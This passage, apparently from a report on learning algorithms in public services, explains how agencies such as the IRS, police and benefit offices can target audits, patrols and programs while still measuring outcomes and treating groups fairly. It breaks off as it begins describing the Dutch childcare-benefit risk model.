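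Analyzing only the results that have arrived, instead of waiting for all of them, can give a misleading estimate. Suppose an agency has ordered 100 audits, 80 are complete and 20 of those found a violation. The apparent rate is 25 percent, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 20 to 40 percent, and it may well be higher than 25 if disputed cases take longer. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) extends confidence sequences to this situation by widening the interval to allow for audits still in progress. The method remains valid even if the time an audit takes depends on what it finds.

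The hardest of these problems is interference, where one person's assignment changes another's result. In their standard form, all four methods assume this does not happen. That assumption is doubtful for a training program whose graduates compete for the same jobs, or for an inspection that prompts neighboring firms to fix their own hazards. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) replaces each person's option with an "exposure" that also depends on what the people connected to them received. This requires a map of the connections and much more exploration. With two options and three neighbors per person, combining a person's own option with the number of neighbors who got the first option produces eight exposures to compare.

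### What an agency can claim

How much an agency needs to explore depends on what it wants to conclude. The table shows how many people it would need in a simple case with two programs, success rates near 50 percent and a true difference of 10 percentage points. The figures assume fixed odds and no drift.

| Claim | People needed, even split | People needed, 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better program, with a 90% chance of being right | 160 | 460 |
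| Estimate the difference to within 5 points | 1,540 | 4,270 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points for a group that makes up a quarter of applicants | 6,150 | 17,070 |

A claim to have found the best option requires the least exploration, because the system can drop clearly bad options early and concentrate on the close contenders. But the winner's recorded success rate tends to overstate its true rate. In the three-person example, both programs succeed half the time, yet the one that finishes with the higher recorded rate shows a 69 percent success rate on average. This happens even though each program, considered on its own, has an average recorded rate below 50 percent. An agency can avoid this problem by running a final, evenly split batch after it has chosen the winner and reporting only that batch's result.

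To estimate the size of an effect, the agency must also assign a minimum share of people to its existing service. It must base that minimum on how precise it wants the estimate to be, and should set it before launch.

Claims about subgroups need a floor within each group. In the job-search experiment in Jordan, with 3,770 people in 16 groups, the 5 percent floor alone would have guaranteed only about 12 people per option in each group if the groups had been the same size. Searching many groups for a promising result also raises the risk of a false positive. If a program has no effect on anyone, separate tests at the 5 percent significance level in 16 groups have a 56 percent chance of finding at least one apparent effect. *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024) provides tests that account for choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data, but they cannot make up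 for too few people in a group.

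## Measuring the people the system does not select

When an agency compares two training programs, it can record a result for everyone it assigns. An agency that decides whom to inspect, audit or test has a bigger gap in its data, because it records no result for the people it does not select. A tax agency, for example, does not know how much it would have recovered from the returns it did not audit.

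Suppose inspectors visit the 100 riskiest of 10,000 workplaces and find violations at 40. From these results alone, the agency can tell only that the total number of violators is between 40 and 9,940. If inspectors also visit 100 workplaces chosen at random from the other 9,900 and find violations at five, the agency can estimate a total of about 535, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 200 to 1,160. Inspectors find far fewer violators on the random visits than on the targeted ones, but the random visits provide almost all of the agency's information about the total.

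Increasing the number of targeted visits would not fill the measurement gap. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* shows that if scores determine which cases are audited, a simple average of the audited cases can stay wrong no matter how many audits the agency does.

### How a feedback loop develops

A feedback loop occurs when a system's choices produce the data that then confirm those choices. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies how this happens when police use software to send patrols where past records show the most crime.

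A model of predictive policing has one officer, two areas and an urn. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. Crimes in the other area go unrecorded that day.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each color. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at some value, and every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Half the time, one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If the urn starts with hundreds of balls, the share stays close to where it began, so an imbalance in old records persists even though crime is equally common in both areas.

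Ensign and colleagues prove that when crime rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, even if an officer sees a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. The proof concerns the very long run, and the drift is slow when rates are this close. If the model starts with 100 balls of each color, A would typically still get about 35 percent of patrols after 1.4 million visits.

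Larger differences between areas matter sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime and letting old records gradually expire. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 57 percent of them to the area with more recorded incidents. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model moved toward sending all patrols there.

The urn model is wrong because it counts recorded crimes without adjusting for the number of patrols. If two areas have the same crime rate but one gets nine times as many patrols, that area will produce about nine times as many records. Feedback can also exaggerate a real difference. In the model in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (2026), people with a recorded history of a rare event are three times as likely as other people to have a new one, and their events are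 also more likely to be detected. In the records, they appear 14 times as likely to have one when detection is moderately uneven, and 49 times as likely when it is very uneven.

### Random checks and reweighting

Sending the officer to a random area each day would break the loop, because the records would then reflect the crime rates. It would also give up the benefit of targeting. Ensign and colleagues propose keeping the targeted patrols and correcting the records instead.

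Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and sees a crime on 10 percent of days in each. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction drops each record with a probability equal to the area's share of patrols. It therefore discards 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's, which leaves nine in each. Inverse-probability weighting also makes the two areas equal but keeps every record, since 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 are both 100.

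Because this correction changes only the software's input data, an agency can apply it to a product whose workings the vendor keeps secret. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a version of PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police used. In 300 simulated years, the uncorrected system's patrol shares varied widely from run to run. With the correction, they centered on the true crime ratio but remained noisy.

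Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby, and their reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. If A's crime rate is 10 percent and B's is 20, and the system weights reports and officers' observations equally, then under the model's formula A receives 27 percent of patrols in the long run, although it has a third of the crime.

Ensign and colleagues assume that officers notice crime, and residents report it, at the true rate everywhere. If officers in one area stop more people for minor offenses, neither random patrols nor reweighting will remove that difference. Reweighting also works only if every area keeps some chance of being patrolled.

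### Finding tax evasion and measuring it

Police in the urn model want only to distribute patrols correctly. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, wants to audit the people who owe the most, but it must also estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay. It has traditionally used two sets of audits, a random sample to estimate the gap and a targeted group to collect money.

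Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, examined whether one set of audits could both maximize reward and produce a reliable population estimate. The team, which included IRS researchers, used the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014. Because all of these returns had already been audited, the researchers could let an algorithm choose some of them, show it only those results, and compare its estimate with the results for all the returns. The study was a simulation, so no taxpayer was audited because of it.

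For each year, the algorithm could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Its reward was the additional tax the audit had found. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the algorithm picked returns at random in the first two years. The researchers repeated the exercise 20 times, using a different random 80 percent of the returns each time.

Their new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, goes through the following steps each year:

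1. **Predict.** A model trained on earlier audits uses about 500 items from each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find.
2. **Take the top returns.** The system audits a fixed number of the returns with the highest predictions. In the versions reported below, these account for 480 of the 600 audits.
3. **Transform the risk.** The system converts every other prediction into a score. One version uses $\hat\rho_a = e^{\alpha \hat r_a}$, where $\hat r_a$ is the prediction for return *a*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With α at 0, all returns have the same score. With α at 5, the highest possible score is 148 times the lowest.
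4. **Form strata.** It groups returns with similar scores into bins, or strata.
5. **Draw at known probabilities.** For each of the remaining 120 audits, it draws a bin with a probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return at random within it.
6. **Weight.** After the audits, it divides each randomly drawn result by that return's chance of selection. The top returns count once each, because their selection was certain.

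If the system makes *m* random draws, and bin *h* contains $N_h$ returns and has probability $\pi_h$ on each draw, a return in that bin has a selection probability of

$$p_a = \frac{m\,\pi_h}{N_h}$$

Leaving aside the survey weights that make the IRS sample represent the whole country, the estimated average for all *N* returns is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{top}} r_a + \sum_{\text{drawn}} \frac{r_a}{p_a}\right)$$

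where $r_a$ is the extra tax found on return *a*. The results then go into the training data for the next round of predictions.

An example with 10,000 returns shows how unequal the weights can become. After the top 480, suppose the other 9,520 fall into three bins.

| Bin | Returns | Chance per draw | Expected audits | Returns each audit represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,000 | 2.5% | 3 | 2,667 |
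| Medium risk | 1,200 | 27.5% | 33 | 36 |
| High risk | 320 | 70% | 84 | 3.8 |

If one of the low-risk audits finds $3,000, it adds $8 million to the estimated total, or $800 to the estimated average per return. The system also has about a 5 percent chance of auditing none of the 8,000 low-risk returns in a given year. The method therefore lets the agency set a minimum chance for every bin, a form of probability floor. Raising this minimum from 2.5 to 5 percent would halve the influence of each low-risk audit.

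### What the simulation found

The table compares the bin method with greedy selection, which always audits the returns with the highest predictions, and with two ways of adding random audits. Average error is how far the estimates were from the true average after errors in opposite directions canceled out. Spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs. Overall error combines the two.

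| Method | Tax found | Average error | Spread | Overall error | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Bin method, favoring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Bin method, favoring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, model estimates total | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
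| 10% random, only random audits used for total | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

The bin method found more than three times as much tax as random selection and only 5 percent less than greedy selection, a gap within the study's margin of error. Its errors nearly canceled out over many repetitions, but an agency that publishes one figure a year could still be far off in any given year. With a spread of 31 percent, roughly one estimate in three would miss the true figure by more than 31 percent, and a 95 percent interval would extend about 61 percent on each side.

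Greedy selection produced estimates that varied less but were more biased. It estimated the total by using a model to predict the result for every return, including kinds it seldom audited. Making a tenth of the audits random cut the average error from 16.4 to 6.1 percent and reduced the tax found by about 5 percent.

That mixture also had the lowest overall error in the table, lower even than auditing entirely at random. This is partly because its model used earlier years' audits, whereas the weighted estimates used only the current year's. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. Their figures make the choice less clear, because an official who wanted an estimate close to the truth in a particular year would have done best with the biased method.

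The argument for an unbiased method is that an agency could not measure how far off a biased one was. The researchers could calculate the 6.1 percent error only because they already had the result of every audit. An agency would not have those results, and the error could grow if taxpayers found a form of evasion that was absent from the model's data. Random errors also shrink when an agency averages several years of estimates, if the errors are independent from year to year. Over nine years, the bin method's spread would fall from 31 to about 10 percent, but averaging would not reduce a systematic error of 16 percent.

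A separate random sample is simpler and easier to explain than the bin method, so the bin method has to perform better to justify its complexity. When a fifth of the audits were random and the estimate used only those, the spread was 29.9 percent, close to that of the first bin version, and the audits found $38.7 million. The bin method found about 7 percent more tax with similar precision. This comparison may overstate the bin method's advantage, because the researchers tried 480 combinations of settings for it and only eight for the simpler method.

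Greedy selection might do worse elsewhere. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it explored by accident, because its predictions were poor and the mix of returns changed each year, so it kept auditing people who turned out to owe little. The simulation also selected about one return in 19, whereas the real sample includes about one in 10,000, or roughly 14,000 of some 140 million. The simulation treated all audits as equally expensive, and it capped the largest adjustments, which made the estimates more stable.

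### The cost of random checks

Most people selected for random audits owe little or nothing. At the rates in the table, random selection would subject about 319 people a year to an audit that found less than $200, compared with 219 under greedy selection and 226 under the bin method. Such an audit takes up the taxpayer's time and causes worry, and Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that it can make people less compliant later.

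The agency has no particular reason to suspect the people the system does not select, so it can justify only as many random checks on them as the estimate requires. It should also make each check as light as possible, for example by asking for a few documents when those would be enough to settle the matter.

Removing all random checks would raise the share of audits that find something, but the agency could then miss a new kind of evasion. Greedy testing at the Greek border could have missed a sudden outbreak in the same way. Random checks may also deter evasion, because people who know they will never face an audit have less reason to comply. The simulation did not measure this effect.

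Random selection cannot correct for what auditors miss. Henderson and colleagues warn that even the IRS's detailed random audits may understate evasion by people with very high incomes. An estimate based on these audits can be an unbiased measure of what an audit would find and still understate what people owe.

### What US law requires

Federal law sometimes requires agencies to keep measuring. Under Title 31, § 3352 of the U.S. Code, a payment is improper if the agency should not have made it or paid the wrong amount. If a program may have significant improper payments, the agency must produce a "statistically valid estimate" of them or use another method approved by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Improper payments are significant if they may exceed $100 million a year, or both $10 million and 1.5 percent of the program's spending. For the IRS, the requirement applies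 to certain tax credits, not to the tax gap as a whole.

OMB's 2018 guidance called for a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Henderson and colleagues calculated that meeting that standard in their simulation would have taken about 975 random audits a year, more than the entire budget of 600. Under the current guidance, OMB's *M-21-19* (2021), a plan is statistically valid if it produces an estimate with a confidence interval, and the agency and its statistician choose a suitable interval. OMB (2026) kept this guidance in force when it revised its wider rules on internal control in March.

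An unbiased estimate with a very wide interval would technically meet this definition, but each agency's inspector general reviews the estimates every year and considers whether the method is accurate and suits the program. A system that selects only high-risk cases would have more trouble, because it could not calculate a sound interval for the cases it never selects.

The guidance also requires an agency to report a payment as "unknown" if reviewers cannot yet tell whether it was proper. The agency must add unknown payments to improper ones when checking whether the program exceeds the legal threshold. This stops it from lowering its apparent error rate by leaving difficult cases unresolved. *Payment Integrity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives an estimated total of $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025 and says this total is incomplete.

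### Better ways to combine the two goals

Targeting can make an estimate more precise. Suppose one taxpayer owes $900 and another owes $100, and the agency can audit only one. It estimates the total owed by dividing the amount it finds by the probability of choosing that taxpayer. If it chooses the first with a probability of 90 percent and the second with 10 percent, the estimate is either 900/0.9 or 100/0.1. Both equal $1,000, the correct total. If the agency chose by coin toss, the estimate would be either $1,800 or $200.

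Chugg, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation*, tested selection in proportion to predicted reward and found that it could beat random selection on both revenue and precision. The gain in precision depends on good predictions. Suppose two taxpayers each owe $900, but the predictions give one of them only a 10% chance of being audited. Auditing that person would produce an estimate of $9,000 for the total owed, when the true total is $1,800. Revenue and precision conflict when targeting is more aggressive than proportional selection. Such targeting finds much more money, but it reduces the chance of auditing lower-risk returns, so each of their results needs a larger weight.

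Chugg and colleagues manage this conflict with a method called entropy sampling, which gives each case its own probability instead of putting it in a bin. For a single selection, the probability is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{e^{\hat\varphi(x)/\beta}}{\sum_z e^{\hat\varphi(z)/\beta}}$$

Here $\hat\varphi(x)$ is the predicted reward for case *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum is over all available cases. A larger β spreads the selections more evenly. If two cases have predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, the first is 20 times as likely to be selected when β is 0.2, but only 2.7 times as likely when β is 0.6. An agency could publish and explain β more easily than the bin method's several interacting settings.

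On four public datasets (two population surveys, voter turnout and insurance claims), entropy sampling mostly gave more precise estimates than the bin method for the same reward. It sometimes lost this advantage when the system did little targeting. None of the datasets contained tax audits, so the result does not show how much the IRS would gain.

Public health agencies face the same conflict when they decide where to test for a disease. *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (Xiao, Presanis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network that can test at only some of its locations each week. A model predicts the chance that infections at each location will exceed a threshold, and the system is more likely to test where that chance is high. Some versions also explore locations that have gone longest untested, or "frontier" locations that look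 less risky than their neighbors.

The adaptive versions detected outbreaks better than random testing or testing at a fixed set of sites, which many health agencies use. Exploring the frontier caught outbreaks sooner than targeting by predicted risk alone. This suggests that an agency can make exploration less wasteful by using what it knows about how a problem spreads. Inverse-probability weighting reduced the bias in estimated infection levels for some versions, particularly those that explored more freely, but the share of intervals that contained the true value varied across versions.

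Many people get tested because they have symptoms or have met an infected person, so the share of positive results overstates how common the disease is. *A Counterfactual Framework for Estimating Infectious Disease Prevalence under Repeated Testing* (2026) estimates each group's chance of being tested and weights the results accordingly. In simulations, this gave more accurate figures than the share of positive tests. On some days nobody in certain groups was tested, so weighting could not show how many of their members were infected. Those groups had little effect on the total because they were small, usually about 100 people or fewer.

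## Fairness between groups

A group that makes up a small share of applicants has little effect on an overall estimate, so a learning allocation system can have good average results while serving that group badly. A single fairness score may not reveal this, because it can obscure four separate questions: who receives the resource, who benefits from it, who bears the burden of exploration, and which groups the system learns enough about to decide well.

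### Four questions with different answers

Suppose an employment office sees 100 applicants a week, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority. Program A gets 50 percent of majority applicants into work, and program B gets 40 percent. For the minority, the rates are reversed, perhaps because B includes language lessons. The office doesn't know these rates, so it splits everyone evenly between the programs for two weeks. The majority's results then favor A, and the office sends 90 percent of all applicants to A until a group's own results justify a change.

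If the two programs differ by 10 percentage points, the office needs results from about 160 people, split evenly between them, to have a 90 percent chance of picking the better program. In the first two weeks, it gets results from 180 people in the majority and 20 in the minority. After that, nine in ten minority applicants go to A, so the office learns little about how B works for them. It needs about 40 more weeks to be as certain which program is better for the minority.

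| Question | Measure | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the resource? | Share sent to program A after week 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Who benefits? | Share who find work after week 2 | 49% | 41% |
| Who bears the exploration? | Share sent to the program the office ranks lower | 10% | 10% |
| About whom does the office learn enough? | Time to a 90% chance of picking the right program | 2 weeks | 42 weeks |

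Under an even lottery, 45 percent of each group would find work. The office's rule raises the overall rate to 48.2 percent but lowers the minority's to 41 percent. Over the 40 weeks, 144 more majority applicants and 16 fewer minority applicants find work than under a lottery. An auditor who compared only the groups' odds of getting each program would find them equal.

The answers can differ in real programs too. In the job-search experiment in Jordan, Syrians and Jordanians started with the same chance of receiving each kind of help, but none of the help improved employment among Jordanians. Greece's border-testing system guaranteed regular tests only for types of traveler with enough arrivals, so it produced less information about rarer types. The US tax authority faces the fourth question as its sample of low-income tax-credit claimants shrinks.

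### When one group's data changes another group's treatment

In the employment example, the minority suffers because its needs differ from the majority's. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that a majority can make a minority worse off even when the same option is best for everyone.

In one example, an app gives driving directions to travelers who must cross one of two bridges, and it has to learn which is faster. The majority, 95 percent of travelers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95 percent can reach only the bottom bridge and 5 percent can reach either. The app uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, which favors options it has tried less.

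If the app serves everyone, it soon has plenty of data on the top bridge from the majority, so it tends to send travelers who have a choice over the bottom bridge. If it serves only the minority, it has more data on the bottom bridge and tends to send those travelers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority when the top bridge is faster and helps them when the bottom bridge is faster.

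Raghavan and colleagues measure the harm by minority regret, the part of the system's total regret that falls on the minority. When the top bridge is better, minority regret stays below a fixed limit if the app serves the minority alone, but grows in proportion to the square root of the number of travelers, *T*, if it serves everyone. When the bottom bridge is better, these results are reversed. They also prove that no algorithm can always keep minority regret close to the lower of these two levels. In their example, the bridges differ by only 1/√*T*, which is too little for any algorithm to reliably tell in time which is better. An agency therefore cannot protect a minority simply by ignoring the majority's data.

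The proof concerns how regret grows, and the amounts in the example are small. Only one traveler in 400 has a choice of bridge, so even if the app sent all of them the wrong way, the loss would be at most

$$T \times \frac{1}{400} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{400}$$

If the reward is 1 for a good trip and 0 for a bad one, this comes to 2.5 good trips lost among a million travelers. The model also has no capacity limits, so one person's assignment never takes a place from someone else. The result shows that the harm can occur, but an agency would need its own data to estimate how large it is.

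The harm nearly disappears if people's circumstances vary enough. In a model by Raghavan and colleagues, every characteristic of every option varies slightly at random, and the system updates in batches. A greedy rule, which always chooses the option that looks best, then does almost as well for the minority as any algorithm would, whether that algorithm uses everyone's data or only the minority's. The natural variety among people provides the information that the system would otherwise need to get by exploring, so it need not give anyone an option that looks worse.

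The proof assumes that rewards follow a linear formula shared by both groups, and that applicants vary in ways that real applicants may not. If program B operates only in the capital, small variations in rural applicants' characteristics will not produce data on how well B works for them. An agency that wants to rely on a greedy rule should therefore check, for each group, whether its members end up in different programs.

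### What the remedies cost

A group-specific probability floor makes the system keep trying each option within a group. In the employment example, the office could split minority applicants evenly across the programs until their own results indicated which one worked better for them. This would take about 14 more weeks instead of 40. Over the 40 weeks, the floor would produce about 24 more jobs for minority applicants, allowing for a 10 percent chance that the office still picks the wrong program.

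But the office does not know in advance whether the groups differ. If A were better for both, the minority would get about eight fewer jobs under the same floor. On these figures, the floor is worth having if the chance that the minority needs a different program is at least one in four. Because the people who would miss out on jobs belong to the group the floor is meant to protect, the office should ask that group's representatives before setting it.

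A minimum share reserves some of the resource for a group. In the earlier example, a training place raises the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points in one group and 6 in the other. Reserving 50 places for the second group that would otherwise have gone to the first means that two fewer people find work, on average. The reservation guarantees the group places, but they may be in the wrong program. The agency may also meet the target by serving the easiest cases within the group. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of this "fairness gerrymandering," in which a subgroup does badly while the average for the whole group looks acceptable.

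Welfare weights count a gain to one group as worth more than the same gain to another. They let an agency state its priorities openly, but they can have abrupt effects. In the training example, any weight below 1.67 on the second group leaves every place with the first, because 6 × 1.67 is about 10. Any higher weight gives every place to the second group until everyone in it has been served. The change is more gradual when the benefit of a place varies within each group.

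Using a separate model for each group prevents the majority's results from determining what happens to the minority. But it also discards useful information when the groups respond alike, so a small group may have to go through more exploration to establish what the majority's data would already have shown. Partly pooling the groups' results, as in the Jordan experiment, is a compromise, but estimates for a small group remain uncertain until that group has produced results of its own.

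En and colleagues propose protecting individuals instead of groups. Their rule limits the difference in expected benefit between two people who arrive in the same batch:

$$\left|\,v_1 - v_2\,\right| \le \frac{d_{12}}{\gamma}$$

Here *v₁* and *v₂* are the two people's expected benefits, *d₁₂* measures how different the people are, and γ sets how strict the rule is. If *d₁₂* is 0.05, their expected benefits may differ by at most 5 percentage points when γ is 1, and by at most 1 point when γ is 5. The system cannot give both people the last available place, so it meets the limit by giving similar people similar lotteries.

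En and colleagues prove that the best allocation under this rule achieves at least a fraction of the maximum welfare possible without it, and that this fraction shrinks no faster than 1/γ. When they tested an algorithm that follows the rule, using survey data about refugees in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, total welfare stayed close to the best achievable. A standard algorithm without the rule treated a significant proportion of people unfairly by the same criterion.

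The rule depends on someone deciding how different two people are, a judgment as contestable as any welfare weight. If a long journey to work counts as a relevant difference, the rule can justify a worse outcome for everyone in a remote neighborhood. The rule also applies only within a batch, so it does not help an applicant who arrived a month earlier, when the system had less data.

### Free rides to court

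In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) argue that an agency should ask people which outcomes they prefer, including how much efficiency they would give up for equality, and then have the algorithm pursue those preferences. Their example is a hypothetical program of free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. The public defender represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, and a client who misses a court date may face an arrest warrant and weeks or months in jail.

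An efficient program would give rides to the clients whose chance of appearing in court rises most per dollar. This favors people who live near the courthouse, since their rides are cheap. The county's Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away than its white clients. Using records of 65,193 court dates from 2017 to 2023, the researchers estimated that an efficient program with $50,000 a year would spend an average of $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

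The program could instead spend the same amount on each group, but the money would then pay for fewer rides in total, and more people would miss court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object to imposing such a rule without considering its consequences. They make the same objection to equalizing error rates, which here would mean that in each group, the same proportion of the people a ride would have helped did not get one. Either rule would fix a balance between equality and court appearances, possibly one that nobody wants.

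Their alternative is to state the balance in a formula. For a preference about spending, the value of a policy π is

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \sum_g \lambda_g \left|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid g] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\,\right|$$

The first term is the average reward, such as the share of clients who appear in court. The second is the gap between average spending on each group *g* and average spending on everyone, multiplied by λ_g. If λ_g is 0.004, a gap of one dollar counts as much as four missed appearances per 1,000 clients. Officials could choose λ_g by showing people several possible outcomes and asking which they prefer.

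Before the program starts, nobody knows how much a ride helps each client. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of *Learning to Be Fair*, therefore combined the formula with a contextual bandit. The procedure first assigns help at random to a small number of clients. For each later client, it does the following:

1. It estimates every kind of client's chance of appearing in court under each option, using the results so far.
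2. It adjusts these estimates to encourage exploration, using Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence-bound rule.
3. It solves an optimization problem to find the assignment probabilities that give the highest value of *U* within the budget.
4. It assigns the client to an option using those probabilities, then records whether the client appears.

The researchers simulated this with data on white and Vietnamese clients, each of whom could get a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. The budget averaged $5 a client and λ was 0.004. They ran 2,000 simulations of 1,000 clients and compared the bandit rules with an ordinary randomized trial. Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound rule had much lower regret than the trial, and at every stage they had also learned a better policy for future clients. Stopping the trial early reduced its regret but left it with a worse final policy. Epsilon-greedy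 had less regret than the trial but was slower to find a good policy.

The table gives average spending on Vietnamese clients in these simulations, calculated from the gaps the preprint reports.

| Assignment rule | With a penalty for unequal spending | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | $2.79 | $1.64 |
| Thompson sampling | $3.79 | $2.81 |
| Epsilon-greedy | $3.71 | $2.62 |

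The penalty raised spending on Vietnamese clients by about a dollar under every rule but left them well below the $5 average. The choice of bandit rule mattered about as much. Spending on Vietnamese clients was no higher under the upper-confidence-bound rule with the penalty than under Thompson sampling without it. An agency that publishes only the value of λ would therefore leave out a technical choice that affects one group about as much as the penalty does.

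Adding the equality preference may not require much more data. The preprint gives upper limits on the sample size needed to learn a nearly optimal policy from a randomized trial, and these limits are the same with and without the spending penalty. The agency can calculate how much a policy will spend on each group before it knows whether the rides work. If it wanted to equalize benefits instead, it could not calculate them in advance, because they are what it is trying to learn.

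Nobody has run the program, so these results depend on the simulated effects of rides and vouchers. The county spending estimates assume that everyone who gets a ride appears in court, although the researchers cite evidence that untargeted ride offers may not raise attendance at appointments. They also note that US law often bars agencies from using race to allocate resources, in which case an agency might use neighborhood or income instead. They suggest that judges could reduce jail time more simply by not issuing warrants for missed court dates, a penalty that an allocation algorithm treats as fixed.

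### How scarcity widens relative gaps

Officials can spread a free-ride budget thinly, but other programs serve people strictly in order of priority. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that under a strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances of receiving a resource can grow without limit as the resource becomes scarcer, even while the difference in percentage points stays small.

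Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. The 100 people with the highest priority include 99 from the first group and one from the second. Everyone else has the same lower priority and enters a lottery for the remaining resources.

| Places | Chance in first group | Chance in second group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 5.2 points | 1.1 |
| 200 | 14.6% | 5.4% | 9.3 points | 2.7 |
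| 100 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 points | 99 |
| 50 | 4.95% | 0.05% | 4.9 points | 99 |

When the number of places falls from 100 to 50, someone in the first group is still 99 times as likely to get one as someone in the second. The difference between their chances halves, however, so an official might report that inequality has fallen. The ratio stops growing once only top-priority people get places. The rarer the second group is among those people, the higher the ratio's limit, which has no upper bound if the group can be almost absent.

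Moon and Guha also used counts of people in shelters in a large North American city to compare refugees with other homeless people under a policy that houses families before single adults. With housing for 5 percent of the shelter population, 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of others would get it, making refugees about 26 percent more likely to be housed. If the city instead reserved 70 percent of the housing for families and 30 percent for single adults, the relative gap would fall to 13 percent. Both gaps are modest, so the extreme ratios in the theory do not arise in every program.

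A ratio can also exaggerate a problem. In the last row of the table, the two groups' chances of missing out are nearly the same, at 95.05 and 99.95 percent. If the first group has far more urgent needs, a large ratio may be what the public wants. An agency can publish both the difference and the ratio, and explain why it ranks people as it does.

Moon and Guha studied a single round of allocation with fixed priorities. In a system that learns, a group with little data may get cautious scores close to the average, which would keep its members out of the top ranks. A shortage would then hurt that group most and leave fewer places through which the system could learn more about it. Allocating some of the places by equal lottery would interrupt this process.

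### How the public weighs equity and efficiency

Surveys suggest that many Americans would give up some efficiency for a more equal distribution. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 297 people to choose among five ways of dividing a budget for rides to court between Black and white clients in an imaginary county where Black clients lived farther from court. The vast majority accepted fewer court appearances in exchange for more spending on Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans preferred roughly equal spending, but opinions varied widely within each party.

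Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, surveyed 1,532 people about a trade-off faced by GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food benefits. GetCalFresh spent about $400 a day on online advertising in San Diego. Spanish speakers made up 23 percent of the county's adults in poverty but only about 7 percent of the people who applied through the advertisements, because reaching them cost more. In one version of the survey, advertising only in English would bring in 36 English speakers and three Spanish speakers a day. Advertising only in Spanish would bring in more Spanish speakers (13) but only seven English speakers, reducing the daily total from 39 people to 20.

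Respondents compared six ways of dividing the budget, two at a time. When reaching a Spanish speaker cost as much as reaching six English speakers, 27 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans most preferred the option that reached the most people. The figures were almost the same, 26 and 46 percent, when it cost as much as reaching three. So a majority in each party, though a narrow one among Republicans, was willing to give up some applications.

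When the researchers instead asked whether to help one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, most respondents in both parties chose the English speakers, reversing the earlier result. Koenecke and colleagues argue that this question fits the policy poorly, because GetCalFresh has to divide a budget between two large groups. That is a good reason to prefer the first format, but the reversal also shows how much an agency's choice of question could influence the result. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, a 2023 article in *Public Administration Review*, gives a related reason for caution, concluding that public judgments on these matters are generally intuitive and seldom involve explicit trade-offs.

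After the study, GetCalFresh changed its advertising budget to bring the share of Spanish speakers roughly into line with their share of people in poverty. The survey, however, was in English and did not recruit specifically among people who received food benefits. Neither survey asked who should bear the burden of exploration. Someone may accept fewer court appearances in exchange for equal spending and still object to giving a minority less certain help so that the system can learn about that group.

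### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

In 2013, the Dutch tax administration began using a learning algorithm, the "risk classification model", to find incorrect and possibly fraudulent claims for childcare benefit. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), the model gave each application a risk score and passed high-scoring ones to an official for manual review. The official received no explanation of the score.

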